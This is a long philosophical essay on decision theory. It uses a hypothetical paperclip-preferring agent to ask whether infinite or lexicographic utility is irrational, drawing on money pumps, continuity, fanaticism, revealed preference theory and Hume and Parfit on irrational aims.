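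Kind Clippet violates continuity in two ways. She prefers any chance of a paperclip to mankind's survival, and she won't risk a certain paperclip for mankind's sake. Given the other three axioms, these are the only ways to violate it. Gustafsson has a money pump for each, the Lexi-Optimist Pump and the Lexi-Pessimist Pump, and Kind Clippet is vulnerable to both. The pumps work with anything the agent cares about, not just money, so an exploiter can take human survival from her.

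- In the optimist's pump, she starts with no paperclip and the certainty that mankind survives, which is (0, 1). The exploiter offers her a chance q of a paperclip in return for mankind. She accepts, because (q, 0) beats (0, 1) however small q is.
- In the pessimist's pump, mankind's survival is again certain and she has a chance q of a paperclip, which is very close to 1. Her position is (q, 1). The exploiter offers to make the paperclip certain in return for mankind, and she accepts, because (1, 0) beats (q, 1) for every q below 1.

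In each case she pays a fixed price, and the exploiter can make the change in her chance of a paperclip as small as he likes. Gustafsson proposes that a rational agent never pays on these terms. He calls this the Principle of Limit Unexploitability and admits that it may be less plausible than the principle behind the other arguments, which forbids paying for what one could have kept for free.

| Axiom | Other axioms that Gustafsson's argument assumes | What the exploiter gets |
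|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | Completeness | A certain payment for nothing |
| Independence | Completeness and transitivity | A certain payment for nothing |
| Continuity | Completeness, transitivity and independence | A fixed payment for a change in the odds as small as he likes |

The arguments also need assumptions about how agents make a series of choices and about small differences in price. For example, an agent who prefers one thing to another must still prefer it when it becomes slightly worse. But the most important difference for Kind Clippet is in the last column. The professor ends up with what he had minus $20, which he regards as worse. Kind Clippet ends up with a better chance of a paperclip, which she considers worth what she gives up.

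Nobody can do to her what the dean did to the professor. Each plan open to her leads to a pair of chances, and she ranks plans by those pairs. Because she satisfies independence, learning how a coin has landed never makes her prefer to abandon the best plan, so she carries out a plan at least as good as any other she had. A plan that gave her the same prospects as another, minus a payment, would rank lower, and she would not follow it.

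Gustafsson gives his own example in a note, crediting the philosopher Kowalczyk. An agent compares gambles by the probability of the worst outcome, breaks ties by the probability of the next worst, and so on. She violates continuity but satisfies the other axioms, and no money pump can inflict a sure loss on her. So a ban on sure losses can't establish continuity without the additional principle.

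Gustafsson considers the objection that rationality does not require the additional principle, because an agent who prefers one thing to another by an infinite amount may reasonably give up something for a tiny chance of it. He answers that she should then be willing to give up *any* finite amount for it, "which seems fanatic". But he concedes in a note that infinite differences in preference may be what would justify such behaviour, and that his argument is compelling if the agent has no infinite differences that rationality allows. Kind Clippet has an infinite difference, and we wanted to find out whether rationality allows it. The optimist's pump consists of a single trade, and her willingness to make it at any q is just her infinite preference for the paperclip. A critic who already thinks that preference is irrational will accept the principle, but the principle gives nobody else a new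 reason to think so.

### The St Petersburg game and unbounded utility

Other arguments that seem to count against infinite utility are really about unbounded utility. Most of them use the St Petersburg game, whose prizes double without end.

In *Infinite Prospects*, Russell and Isaacs (2020) describe Lin, who values every extra dollar equally, however many she has. A ticket for the game pays her 2ⁿ dollars if the first heads comes on toss n. If the game stopped after n tosses and paid nothing if none came up heads, it would be worth exactly n dollars to her. The full game is better than every shortened version, so it is worth more to her than any finite sum. But it always pays a finite sum, so it is worth less than anything she prefers to every finite sum. So nothing she could have for certain would be exactly as good as the ticket. Giving the ticket a surreal or other infinite utility doesn't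 avoid this, because an outcome certain to have that utility would still be either better or worse than the ticket.

The ticket also leads Lin to waste money. Suppose she owns a ticket for a game played with one coin, and a stranger in Long Beach offers her $100 and a ticket to an identical game, played with another coin, in exchange for hers. The trip costs only $50, so she goes. As she reaches the door, she learns that the stranger's ticket has won $16. Her own game is still undecided, so her ticket is worth more to her than the $116 she would get, and she goes home without trading. She would have done the same whatever finite sum the stranger's ticket had won. She was therefore certain to spend $50 on the trip and come back with the ticket she set out with.

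Russell and Isaacs trace Lin's trouble to the Countable Sure Thing Principle, which generalises Savage's Sure Thing Principle. Savage's principle says that if we divide the possibilities into finitely many groups, and an agent prefers one act to another given each group, she should prefer it overall. The countable version also allows an endless list of groups. Lin prefers her own ticket given any particular result of the stranger's game, and she prefers the stranger's ticket given any particular result of her own game. The countable version would therefore require her to prefer each ticket to the other.

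The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms don't rule Lin out, because they cover only lotteries with finitely many outcomes. Another LessWrong post, *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes*, explains that an agent can satisfy all four axioms and have unbounded utilities. But to maximise expected utility over lotteries with infinitely many outcomes as well, she must have bounded utilities. Otherwise we could construct a St Petersburg game whose expected utility for her would not be a real number. Savage's axioms for choices under uncertainty are stronger, and Peter Fishburn showed in 1970 that they also imply bounded utility.

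These results are not decisive even against unbounded utilities. Russell and Isaacs quote the philosopher Vann McGee, who thought it absurd that prudence should have a limit. He argued that if your utilities are bounded, then for some future date, you should give up a thousand years of utter happiness starting on that date for a Snickers bar today. Other philosophers imagine Methuselah, who would give up a guaranteed dollar for any chance of a longer life, however small, if that life were long enough. Russell and Isaacs agree that his preferences seem fine, but such preferences let us construct a game that gets him into the same trouble as Lin. They say they are not sure what to think.

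### Why these results miss Kind Clippet

We can't build a St Petersburg game from Kind Clippet's four outcomes. Her two scores are probabilities, so they can't keep doubling without exceeding 1. We can double a 0.3 chance of a paperclip to 0.6, but we can't double it again.

Russell and Isaacs describe an agent, Maggie, who is almost exactly like Kind Clippet. Maggie can go to the aquarium, go to the park or stay at home, and she finds the aquarium infinitely better than the park. Russell and Isaacs represent her gambles by pairs of chances, as we did for Kind Clippet. Maggie violates continuity, but she has none of Lin's problems.

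Kind Clippet also satisfies the infinite version of independence. Suppose two lotteries are each made up of an endless list of smaller lotteries, with the same probabilities on both lists, and every item on the first list is at least as good to her as its counterpart on the second. Then no item on the first list gives her a lower chance of a paperclip than its counterpart, so the first lottery's overall chance is no lower than the second's. If the overall chances are equal, the chances must be equal at every item with positive probability. Each such item on the first list must then be at least as good for mankind as its counterpart, so the first lottery as a whole must be at least as good for mankind as the second. All the sums converge, because no score exceeds 1.

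Russell and Isaacs prove that, assuming completeness and transitivity, an agent satisfies the infinite version of independence exactly when we can represent her preferences by lists of *bounded* utilities in dictionary order, where the lists may be infinitely long. They reject continuity as a requirement of rationality, regarding it as a convenience for mathematicians. But their result rules out some relatives of Kind Clippet. An agent may infinitely prefer today's happiness to tomorrow's, tomorrow's to the next day's, and so on for ever, but she may not infinitely prefer each day's happiness to that of the day before. A collector who found each new paperclip in an endless series infinitely better than the one before would get into trouble like Lin's, because a lottery over the whole series would be better than every prize in it.

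In *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization*, the computer scientist Lehmann draws the same distinction when discussing the economist Robert Aumann's argument that utilities must be bounded. If they weren't, Aumann argued, then however small the chance of winning, some prize would be so good that you would give up a long and happy life for that chance and die if you lost. He found this very unreasonable. Lehmann replies that the argument has no force against an agent who gives a long and happy life infinite utility and prefers nothing to it, because no prize could tempt her to gamble it away.

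Lehmann's example is a patient who will die within weeks unless he has surgery. The operation may give him a long and happy life or kill him at once. Continuity requires that he prefer his remaining weeks to surgery if the chance of success is positive but small enough. A patient who would have the surgery at any positive chance of success violates continuity, but Lehmann says such a patient "cannot be considered irrational outright". This is a good example because many of us can imagine being that patient.

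Lehmann's theory fits Kind Clippet poorly, though, because it also drops independence. It allows somebody to be indifferent between a lottery ticket for a holiday in Hawaii and the same ticket with a magazine as a consolation prize. If Kind Clippet treated mankind like the magazine, she would stop caring about mankind whenever she had a chance of a paperclip.

His reply to Aumann does apply to her. Because nothing outweighs a paperclip for her, she never gambles away a guaranteed one, but she will gamble away mankind for any chance of one, however small. This looks at least as unreasonable as the choice that shocked Aumann.

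### One chance in 10¹⁰⁰

Suppose that Kind Clippet has a 0.5 chance of a paperclip and mankind has a 0.99 chance of surviving the century. She is offered an increase of one in 10¹⁰⁰ in her chance of a paperclip if she lets mankind die out for certain. She must accept. Telling her that the improvement is too small to notice would not change her choice, because she compares the exact chances and the new one is higher.

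Philosophers call a willingness to stake great goods on tiny chances *fanaticism*. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, defines it as the view that for every good outcome, there is a tiny chance of some enormous good that is better, and similarly for bad outcomes and disasters. Kind Clippet doesn't quite fit this definition. She will accept ever smaller chances of the same paperclip, while the ordinary fanatic needs a larger prize each time the chance shrinks. But if she is certain of having both a paperclip and mankind's survival, she won't give that up for a tiny chance of anything.

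Fanaticism is hard to avoid without accepting some other strange result. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, argue that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects is reckless, timid or non-transitive. A reckless theory recommends giving up any sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily tiny chance of an enormous gain. A timid theory permits passing up an arbitrarily large gain to prevent a tiny increase in risk.

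Suppose you are certain to win a prize, and you receive a series of offers. Each offer lowers your chance of winning by a thousandth of its current value and makes the prize a million times better. Each seems worth taking, but after 23,000 of them, your chance of winning is about one in ten billion. If you prefer each offer to the one before, and your preferences are transitive, you must prefer this gamble to the certain prize you began with, which is reckless. You could avoid this conclusion by refusing one of the offers, but that would be timid.

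Wilkinson (2020, *In Defense of Fanaticism*) accepts the reckless conclusion for moral value because he thinks the alternatives are worse. He argues that anyone who avoids fanaticism must turn down attractive trade-offs. They must also either rank pairs of gambles with the same structure inconsistently or be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. Their rankings must also depend on remote events that their choice can't affect, such as what happened in ancient Egypt. Russell examines Wilkinson's case and one of Beckstead and Thomas's arguments, and finds neither persuasive.

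This defence does little to support Kind Clippet, because it applies to agents for whom there is always a still larger prize, and she has only four outcomes. Somebody who valued a paperclip and mankind's survival equally would rank all gambles between those outcomes without being reckless or timid, so nothing forces her into her position. She also has one of the faults that Wilkinson finds in fanaticism's opponents, since a difference in probability of one in 10¹⁰⁰ can decide everything she does. Still, preferring a tiny chance over a great good isn't an obvious error in reasoning, and careful philosophers who know exactly how small the chances are defend some preferences of this kind.

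Our intuitions about such cases are also poor evidence. Russell and Isaacs cite an experiment in which people would pay no more to save 20,000 birds than 2,000. People who can't respond to that difference probably can't judge a chance of one in 10¹⁰⁰ by intuition either. This weakens the case against her, but it doesn't give us a reason to admire her choice.

Continuity does not forbid that choice either. An agent with finite utilities can match any one of Kind Clippet's choices if she values the paperclip enough. Suppose she values it at 10¹⁰¹ and mankind's survival at 1. The extra chance of a paperclip is then worth 10 to her, and mankind's 0.99 chance of survival is worth 0.99, so she too lets mankind die out, although she satisfies all four axioms. If it is irrational to let mankind die for one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of a paperclip, she is irrational as well, and the reason must be how much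 she cares about the paperclip compared with mankind.

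## What definitions of utility by choice can exclude

If we define utility so that nobody can have an infinite amount of it, then Kind Clippet cannot have infinite *utility*, even if nothing is wrong with her reasoning. The commenter who objected to Clippet seems to have had such a definition in mind, since he treated preference as only a construct for predicting decisions. Economists have worked out definitions of this kind in detail.

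### From purchases to utility

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson set out to develop a theory of consumers "freed from any vestigial traces of the utility concept" (quoted in Blume and Easley, *Rationality*, 2007). Most economists then thought nobody could measure utility. Samuelson wanted to start from purchases, which anybody can observe.

If a shopper buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she prefers the first, or at least likes it no less. Samuelson's main condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference, says that she must not reveal the opposite on another day. This shopper breaks it:

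| | Price of a pear | Price of a loaf | Cost of 2 pears and 4 loaves | Cost of 4 pears and 2 loaves | What she buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | £1 | £2 | £10 | £8 | 2 pears and 4 loaves |
| Week 2 | £2 | £1 | £8 | £10 | 4 pears and 2 loaves |

In week 1 she could have bought the other bundle and £2 worth of extra food. If she prefers more food to less, she must prefer the bundle she bought. By the same reasoning, in week 2 she must prefer the other bundle. No fixed utility function that increases with the amount of food can explain both purchases.

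In a longer record, a cycle may appear only across three or more purchases, as when she chooses a first bundle over a second, the second over a third, and the third over the first. The generalised axiom of revealed preference forbids cycles of any length if at least one of the rejected bundles was strictly cheaper than the one she bought. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that a finite record of purchases satisfies this axiom exactly when some continuous utility function, increasing in every good, would lead to those purchases (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024, *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*). *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) notes that Samuelson's programme was meant to eliminate utility but ended up providing ways to construct utility functions from choices.

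The assumption that more is better is essential. Dziewulski and colleagues point out that without it, every record fits a utility function that gives all bundles the same value, because an agent who is indifferent between all bundles might buy any of them.

We can apply Afriat's theorem to Kind Clippet by imagining a shop where she can buy percentage points of the chance of a paperclip at one price and of mankind's chance of survival at another. If she can't afford to make the paperclip certain, she spends all her money on raising its chance. Her purchases never form a forbidden cycle, because they follow a consistent ranking in which more is better. So any finite record of them fits a continuous, real-valued utility function.

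Dziewulski and colleagues report that Philip Reny extended this part of Afriat's result to infinite records, though the function need not then be continuous. In the shop, a function that counts only the chance of a paperclip explains everything Kind Clippet would ever buy, at any prices, because Clippet would spend her money in the same way. Every pound spent on mankind is a pound less for the paperclip, so there are never exact ties for Kind Clippet's concern for mankind to break. A test based on shopping therefore can't exclude her, even if it goes on for ever.

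### From purchases to gambles

Economists extend the method to gambles by treating money in different circumstances as different goods. *New developments in revealed preference theory* (Echenique 2019) surveys the results. Suppose that a promise of £1 if it rains costs 60p, and a promise of £1 if it stays dry costs 40p. An agent spends £10 on promises of £12 if it rains and £7 if it stays dry. Promises of £7 if it rains and £12 if it stays dry would have cost her £9. If she thinks rain and dry weather equally likely, the cheaper combination gives her the same chances of the same sums.

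A single purchase can't violate the weak axiom, but this one rules out expected utility for anyone who likes money and thinks the two kinds of weather are equally likely. Echenique shows that tests of expected utility generally work this way. A risk-averse person should arrange to have more money in one circumstance than another only if she thinks it more likely or the money is cheaper there. If our agent expects rain, her purchase may be sensible, but we can't tell from the purchase alone.

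The method also works when people choose directly between lotteries. In *A comprehensive revealed preference approach to approximate utility maximisation*, Dziewulski (2021) suggests replacing "more is better" with the condition that an agent never picks a lottery when another on offer makes the better prizes more likely. Kind Clippet always meets this condition. But if we could offer her every possible pair of lotteries, her choices would violate continuity, so a definition of utility by choice might seem to exclude her.

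### What it means to rule her out

"Ruling out" infinite utility could mean proving a theorem about Kind Clippet, adopting a rule about the word "utility", or criticising what she does.

Because she violates continuity, no real-valued utility function has expected values that rank all lotteries as she does. The proof of this theorem starts from her choices, so it can't show that she doesn't or couldn't make them. She still takes act B, and Hausner's lists still represent her choices.

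We can stipulate that only real numbers count as utilities, which excludes lists. This is reasonable for many purposes, and it means that Kind Clippet has no utility function and therefore no infinite utility. But the stipulation doesn't change Kind Clippet's preferences.

Economists often make this stipulation for convenience. Mongin (2000), in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, observes that standard textbooks assume continuity to allow the use of ordinary utility functions, without claiming that lexicographic choosers are irrational. He also describes a 1954 experiment in which Kenneth May asked people to choose between possible spouses who differed in intelligence, beauty and fortune. Of 62 replies, 21 amounted to ranking the qualities in order of priority, 24 showed consistent trade-offs, and 17 were circular. Refusing to call the first group's rankings utilities would not change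 which spouses that group chose.

The criticism that Kind Clippet *ought* to choose A needs a premise about rationality. The obvious candidate is that a rational agent's choices must have a real-valued utility, which, given the other axioms, amounts to requiring continuity. Mongin reads the economist John Harsanyi as holding something like this, on the grounds that an agent isn't fully rational in the optimising sense until she can trade her aims off smoothly against one another. Harsanyi may be right, but neither the theorem nor the stipulation gives any reason to think so.

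Kind Clippet fails to maximise utility only in the sense that she has no real-valued utility function to maximise. She does as well as she can by her own ranking. But "fails to maximise utility" sounds like a complaint, so it is easy to slide from there to calling her irrational.

### Willing and able, or just willing

The commenter on LessWrong said that to gain infinite utility from something, you must be willing *and able* to give up infinite resources for it, while Clippet's inventor said that being willing is enough. Their underlying disagreement was about whether an agent's preferences depend on the choices she makes or on those she *would* make.

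If only actual choices count, somebody who has never had to choose between tea and coffee has no preference between them. The theory also becomes useless for prediction. Blume and Easley point out that if we know only that a person has chosen consistently from certain menus, we can infer nothing about what she will choose from a new one. Yet economists fit utility functions to past choices in order to predict new ones, so the functions must describe more than the choices already made.

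Savage's definition of preference is explicitly hypothetical. A person prefers one act to another if she would decide on it if she had to choose between the two and no other act were available. It doesn't matter whether anyone could actually offer her that choice. In Savage's theory, every assignment of outcomes to states of the world is an act, including many that nobody could perform.

On this definition, Kind Clippet's infinite preference for the paperclip is a fact about her choices, because no finite value W for the paperclip matches what she would choose across all possible offers. No finite record of her choices could show this preference, but she could still have it. A behaviourist who accepts hypothetical choices should therefore admit that "she infinitely prefers the paperclip" is meaningful and could be true.

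The behaviourist could resist by counting only offers that somebody could actually make. Suppose that no device could change Kind Clippet's chance of a paperclip by less than one in 10³⁰. Then a finite agent with a W above 10³⁰ would make the same choice as Kind Clippet on every offer that counts, and the behaviourist could say that the two don't differ. But if an engineer then built a more precise device, Kind Clippet would acquire an infinite preference although nothing about *her* had changed. The restriction is also hard to justify, because the probabilities that matter are her own degrees of belief, and the precision of our machines doesn't limit those.

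The commenter's argument still holds where two descriptions agree about every possible choice. Because Clippet has only two ranks of outcome, hypothetical choices can't show whether Clippet's desire is infinite or finite. They also can't show whether Kind Clippet's paperclip is worth ω or 2ω if all her probabilities are real numbers.

There may also be preferences that no choice could express. Suppose an agent would most like somebody to give her a paperclip without being asked. We can't offer her this, because if she picks it from a menu, she has asked for it. If she has the preference anyway, preferences can't simply be choices.

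### Behaviourism and mentalism

People use "revealed preference theory" for Samuelson's research programme, for the claim that choices are the only proper evidence in economics, and for the claim that preferences *are* patterns of choice. Beck distinguishes these uses and calls the last of them behaviourism, which he takes to be a narrow claim about "preference" as a technical term. An economist who tells a waiter that she prefers red wine may be reporting a state of mind, even if the preferences in her models are only patterns of choice.

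Mentalism is the view that preferences are real states of mind. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2012) defends this view and compares preferences to electrons, which we also know about only indirectly.

The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer are the boldest behaviourists. They hold that the content of an economic theory lies entirely in what it implies about choices, so two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory. The philosopher Johanna Thoma offers a more moderate defence. According to Beck, Thoma sees three advantages in treating the mind as a black box. Economists can keep economics clearly separate from psychology, they needn't rely on doubtful accounts of mental processes, and their theories can apply to agents who reach decisions in very different ways. The last seems to me the most important, since economists apply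 the same theory to people, companies and sometimes animals.

Beck replies that functionalism, a kind of mentalism, has the same advantages. Functionalists define a mental state by its causes and effects, and leave open what it is made of. A company and a person could then share a preference even if nothing inside them were alike.

Thoma also argues that the preferences in economic models are much more finely divided than the desires we ordinarily ascribe to people, and that we therefore shouldn't treat the two as the same. Suppose someone drinks coffee on Monday for the taste and tea on Tuesday to stay calm for a meeting. To give her consistent preferences, we have to distinguish tea before an important meeting from tea on a relaxed day. Beck thinks this argument assumes too much about what mental states have to be like.

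The main objection to behaviourism is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. In an example that Beck takes from Thoma, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado. If we infer that she prefers eating wasabi by the spoonful, we will predict her next meal badly. The philosopher Daniel Hausman has pressed this objection for many years. In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (2000), he argues that economists have confused a sensible demand for testable theories with a ban on mentioning states of mind, and that they should abandon the notion of revealed preference.

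Amartya Sen also worried that people sometimes act from commitment and against their own preferences. An agent who had sworn to protect a paperclip might choose exactly as Kind Clippet does without wanting the paperclip.

Critics also say that behaviourism makes preferences useless as explanations. If Kind Clippet's preference for the paperclip is just her pattern of choosing it, then we can't say that she chose B *because* of that preference, since nothing causes itself. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh answers that explanations need not cite causes, and that we can also explain a choice by showing that it belongs to a simple pattern that covers many others. This is a good reply, and it suits Kind Clippet, whose choices all follow from one short rule. But someone who asks why she sacrificed mankind probably wants to know what was going on in her mind.

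### Two agents who always choose alike

The two views differ on how Kind Clippet compares with the Clippet who breaks every tie in mankind's favour out of habit. Both make the same choice from every possible menu, but only Kind Clippet is supposed to prefer the paperclip *infinitely* to mankind's survival, because the other Clippet doesn't care about mankind.

A behaviourist must say that the two agents have the same preferences. Both choose any chance of a paperclip over the certainty of mankind's survival, and both choose mankind's survival over nothing. By the behaviourist's definition, both therefore infinitely prefer the paperclip, even though one of them was originally described as having no infinite preference.

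A mentalist can say that the two agents differ, but he should be able to explain how. Hausman's point about beliefs suggests a test in which we tell both agents that the right button now protects mankind. If Clippet's habit is to press the left button, only Kind Clippet will switch. If Clippet switches too, her habit follows her beliefs about what will save mankind, as a desire would, and a functionalist might wonder whether it has become a desire.

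Clippet and Kind Clippet could still differ in ways that don't affect their choices. Kind Clippet might be distressed to hear of a plague she could do nothing about, while Clippet felt nothing. Dietrich and List argue that economists have no good reason to ignore evidence other than choices, including what people say and what their brains do. The kinds of evidence available to a science change over time, as they did for biologists when microscopes improved. Even if we could only ever observe choices, our theories wouldn't have to be only about choices, just as archaeologists dig up broken pots but have theories about how people lived.

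Thoma and Vredenburgh could accept all this and still treat the two agents as identical when predicting what they will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes them as defending revealed preference at least for empirical economics. Such a defence supports ignoring the difference between the agents for a particular purpose, but the commenter needed the much stronger claim that there is no difference.

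Mentalism doesn't support every claim about infinite utility. Suppose that Clippet has a twin who also cares only about a paperclip and always chooses as she does, but who is said to want it infinitely while Clippet wants it finitely. A mentalist can't reject this just because no choice would reveal the difference, but he needs to say what the twin has that Clippet lacks. Stronger feelings wouldn't be enough, since utility in the standard theory doesn't measure feelings. Dietrich and List agree that we shouldn't posit things without at least indirect evidence, and there is none here. So I think a mentalist should agree with the commenter about the twin.

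Behaviourism does exclude one agent that mentalism allows. If Clippet gives utility ∞ to a paperclip and −∞ to the room with the magnet, some of her acts have no defined expected utility, and she may have no view about which act is better. But if she has to act, she will do one thing or another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if preferences are just dispositions to choose, and a choice is unavoidable, completeness holds automatically. So the behaviourist will say that she prefers one act or is indifferent, while the mentalist can say that she has no attitude at all.

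### A utility function for any behaviour

A definition of utility by choice can also fail in the opposite way, by excluding nobody. If we assign the value 1 to whatever an agent does and 0 to everything she could have done instead, she maximises this function whether she guards her paperclip or melts it down.

The construction does not require an agent. A stone that rolls downhill maximises a function that gives 1 to rolling downhill and 0 to staying put. We also can't use the function to predict anything, because we have to know what happened before we can write the function down.

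A function that assigns values to Clippet's acts after she has chosen looks rather like the one that gives her 1 for having a paperclip and 0 for not having one. But the paperclip function assigns its values to outcomes, in advance, so she would refute it if she chose the lower of two chances of a paperclip, whereas no choice could refute a function whose values we assign to her acts afterwards.

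If the commenter defines utility as whatever an agent's behaviour maximises, and puts no restrictions on the function, then Kind Clippet has a finite utility. But so does everyone and everything else, so we learn nothing about her from the definition. If he requires a single function whose expected values rank all lotteries, the definition excludes her. But he then needs a reason for that requirement, because the idea that utility summarises behaviour doesn't justify it by itself.

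A less obvious way to fit a utility function to any choices is to redescribe the outcomes. Suppose a woman at a market trades oranges for grapes, and a few minutes later trades grapes for oranges. She wants fruit that will keep for a week, so each time she trades away whatever is about to spoil. If we describe the outcomes only as oranges and grapes, her preferences seem unstable, and it seems that a cunning trader could take all her money. Once we also distinguish fresh fruit from old, her choices are consistent.

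Her explanation is good, but we could invent a similar one for anybody. Gustafsson's professor, who paid $60 to end up with his original contract, might have valued "a full professorship that I once gave up" more than "a full professorship that I always had". The philosopher John Broome defends transitivity partly by redescribing options in this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that an option's description should include any effect the alternatives on offer have on how the agent sees it, and that alternatives with no such effect shouldn't change how desirable the option is.

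To stop this from excusing everything, Broome lets us treat two outcomes as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. This rule seems right to me, but it requires judging what is worth caring about, which a definition of utility by choice was supposed to make unnecessary.

Kind Clippet has no inconsistency for redescription to remove, and giving her pairs of chances more elaborate names doesn't produce a real-valued function that ranks them as she does. We could get one by writing the whole menu into each outcome, so that "B when A was available" is worth 1 and "A when B was available" is worth 0, but that function just assigns 1 to whatever she does.

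### The poker player

Choices depend on beliefs, and this causes more trouble than Sam's mistake about the wasabi suggests, because even a sensible choice can fit opposite aims. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has shown this with an example devised by Xavier O'Rourke. Alice is playing poker with Bob. All the shared cards are on the table, and she can only call or fold. She has four tens and will lose only if Bob holds the two cards he needs for a straight flush. He has been betting very confidently, so she might think he has them.

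Alice might want to lose, although we would normally assume that she wants to win. She might like Bob more than the money, and think he will be better company later in the evening if he wins.

| | Alice wants the money | Alice wants Bob to win |
|---|---|---|
| She thinks that she has the better hand | Call | Fold |
| She thinks that Bob has the better hand | Fold | Call |

If Alice calls, she may be confident and trying to win, or pessimistic and trying to lose. Her choice rules out two of the four combinations of belief and aim, but it doesn't show which aim she has. Watching her play earlier hands may not help, since she might have played hard to make Bob's final victory more satisfying. Asking her may not help either, because people often lie about poker and about whom they are attracted to.

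A more general theorem by Armstrong and Sören Mindermann underlies the example. They treat behaviour as the product of an agent's aims and her way of pursuing them, and show that any behaviour fits many combinations of the two. A perfectly rational agent who wants to win behaves just like a perfectly *anti-rational* agent who wants to lose and always picks the worst means to her end. So does an agent with no aims who simply happens to do the same things. Armstrong and Mindermann also prove that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because some of the absurd combinations are about as simple as any explanation can be.

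We therefore have to add assumptions that don't come from the behaviour. With seven cards visible to Alice, Bob could hold any of 990 pairs, and only one of them beats her. If we assume that her beliefs follow these odds and that his confidence doesn't sway her much, she thinks she is winning. If we also assume that she acts sensibly on her beliefs, calling shows that she wants the money. We could instead assume that she wants the money, and infer from the call that she thinks she has the better hand. In everyday life we make such assumptions without noticing, and they are usually right.

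Kind Clippet's choice of B over A can also be explained in several ways. She may infinitely prefer the paperclip and believe the chances we gave her. She may value the paperclip and mankind equally but think that mankind will survive only if she has a paperclip, so that B's 0.51 chance of one is better on both counts. Or she may be anti-rational and hate paperclips.

To rule out the last two, we have to assume that Kind Clippet believes the stated chances and chooses what serves her aims. But we need the same assumptions to conclude that an ordinary agent who chooses A values the paperclip at, say, ten times mankind's survival. So anyone who accepts these assumptions when measuring finite utilities can't reject infinite utility for depending on them.

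## Whether caring so much about a trivial thing is itself irrational

Clippet's inventor called it "stupid" to put infinities into a utility function, but the stupid part might be either the infinity or caring so much about a paperclip. We can separate the two by comparing Kind Clippet with three other agents. The pilgrim infinitely prefers salvation to earthly happiness. The clerk cares about the same two things as Kind Clippet, but her utilities are finite, and she values a paperclip 10¹⁰¹ times as much as mankind's survival. The guardian values mankind's survival 10¹⁰¹ times as much as her own happiness.

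| Agent | Violates continuity | Gives up her other concern for a tiny chance of what she puts first | Puts something trivial first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind Clippet (paperclip, infinite) | Yes | Yes, however tiny | Yes |
| The pilgrim (salvation, infinite) | Yes | Yes, however tiny | No |
| The clerk (paperclip, finite) | No | Yes, down to about one in 10¹⁰¹ | Yes |
| The guardian (mankind, finite) | No | Yes, down to about one in 10¹⁰¹ | No |

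The complaint that no finite record of choices could reveal an infinite preference applies to Kind Clippet and the pilgrim, as does the complaint about the arithmetic of ∞ if we insist on using that number for them. Anyone who objects to staking great goods on tiny chances has to object to all four agents. The complaint about triviality is the only one that applies to Kind Clippet and the clerk but not to the others.

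Few people would call the pilgrim stupid for wanting salvation above everything else, though many think nobody offers it. The clerk satisfies all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, yet seems about as foolish as Kind Clippet. So we ridicule Kind Clippet and the clerk mostly because what they want is a paperclip. Whether they deserve it depends on whether an aim can be irrational at all.

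### Hume's finger and Peter's side dish

David Hume thought that reason could not condemn an aim as such. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), he wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger, or to choose one's own total ruin to spare a stranger the slightest uneasiness. Parfit (1984) explains in *Reasons and Persons* that Hume held this view because he took reasoning to deal only with truth and falsity, and a desire can't be false. On this view, we can criticise someone only for having a desire that rests on a false belief or for choosing means that won't get her what she wants.

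On Hume's instrumental view of rationality, caring a great deal about a trivial thing isn't irrational in itself. That applies equally to Kind Clippet and the clerk, since both would give up the world for something trivial. Hume doesn't say whether the man who would rather see the world destroyed than have his finger scratched has an infinitely strong preference, but his argument applies either way.

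Economists usually take a similar view of tastes. The textbook chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* gives the example of Peter, who would rather have a side serving of mouse droppings than carrots. In the economist's model, this preference isn't irrational by itself, but Peter is irrational if he also prefers being healthy to being unhealthy. If he wanted the droppings even if they made him ill, that criticism would seem not to apply either. Kind Clippet is like this second Peter, because she knows what she would give up for her paperclip and has already ranked it above mankind.

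Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, distinguishes structural requirements of rationality, which concern whether an agent's attitudes fit together, from substantive ones, which concern whether she has good reasons for them. Someone who prefers apples to oranges, oranges to bananas and bananas to apples breaks a structural requirement, while someone who prefers apples to oranges for no reason breaks at most a substantive one. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, including continuity, are all structural. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls decision theory "a minimal account of rationality" because it sets aside the question of which desires are appropriate. The complaint that it is irrational to care so much about a paperclip therefore needs a substantive requirement, and Hume denied that there were any.

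### Pain on a Tuesday

Parfit thinks Hume overlooked something. Besides reasons for believing things, there are reasons for acting, and a desire is open to criticism if it gives us no reason to act on it. When I read a book, my reason is usually that the book is witty or explains something, and only rarely that I want to read it. The reason lies in what makes the book worth reading. If so, we can ask of any aim whether it is worth wanting, and Parfit concludes that it is irrational to want something that is in no respect worth wanting. (He uses "irrational" to mean "open to rational criticism", which can be mild or severe.)

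His best-known example is a man who cares equally about the quality of all his future experiences, except those on Tuesdays. When a Tuesday comes, he minds pain as much as anyone. But he never cares about pain on a *future* Tuesday, so he would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a much milder one next Wednesday. He has no false beliefs that might excuse this. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he will be the one who suffers, and that the names of the days are a convention.

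The argument is that the man prefers agony on Tuesday only because it will be on a Tuesday, which is no reason to prefer it, and that preferring the worse of two pains for no reason is irrational.

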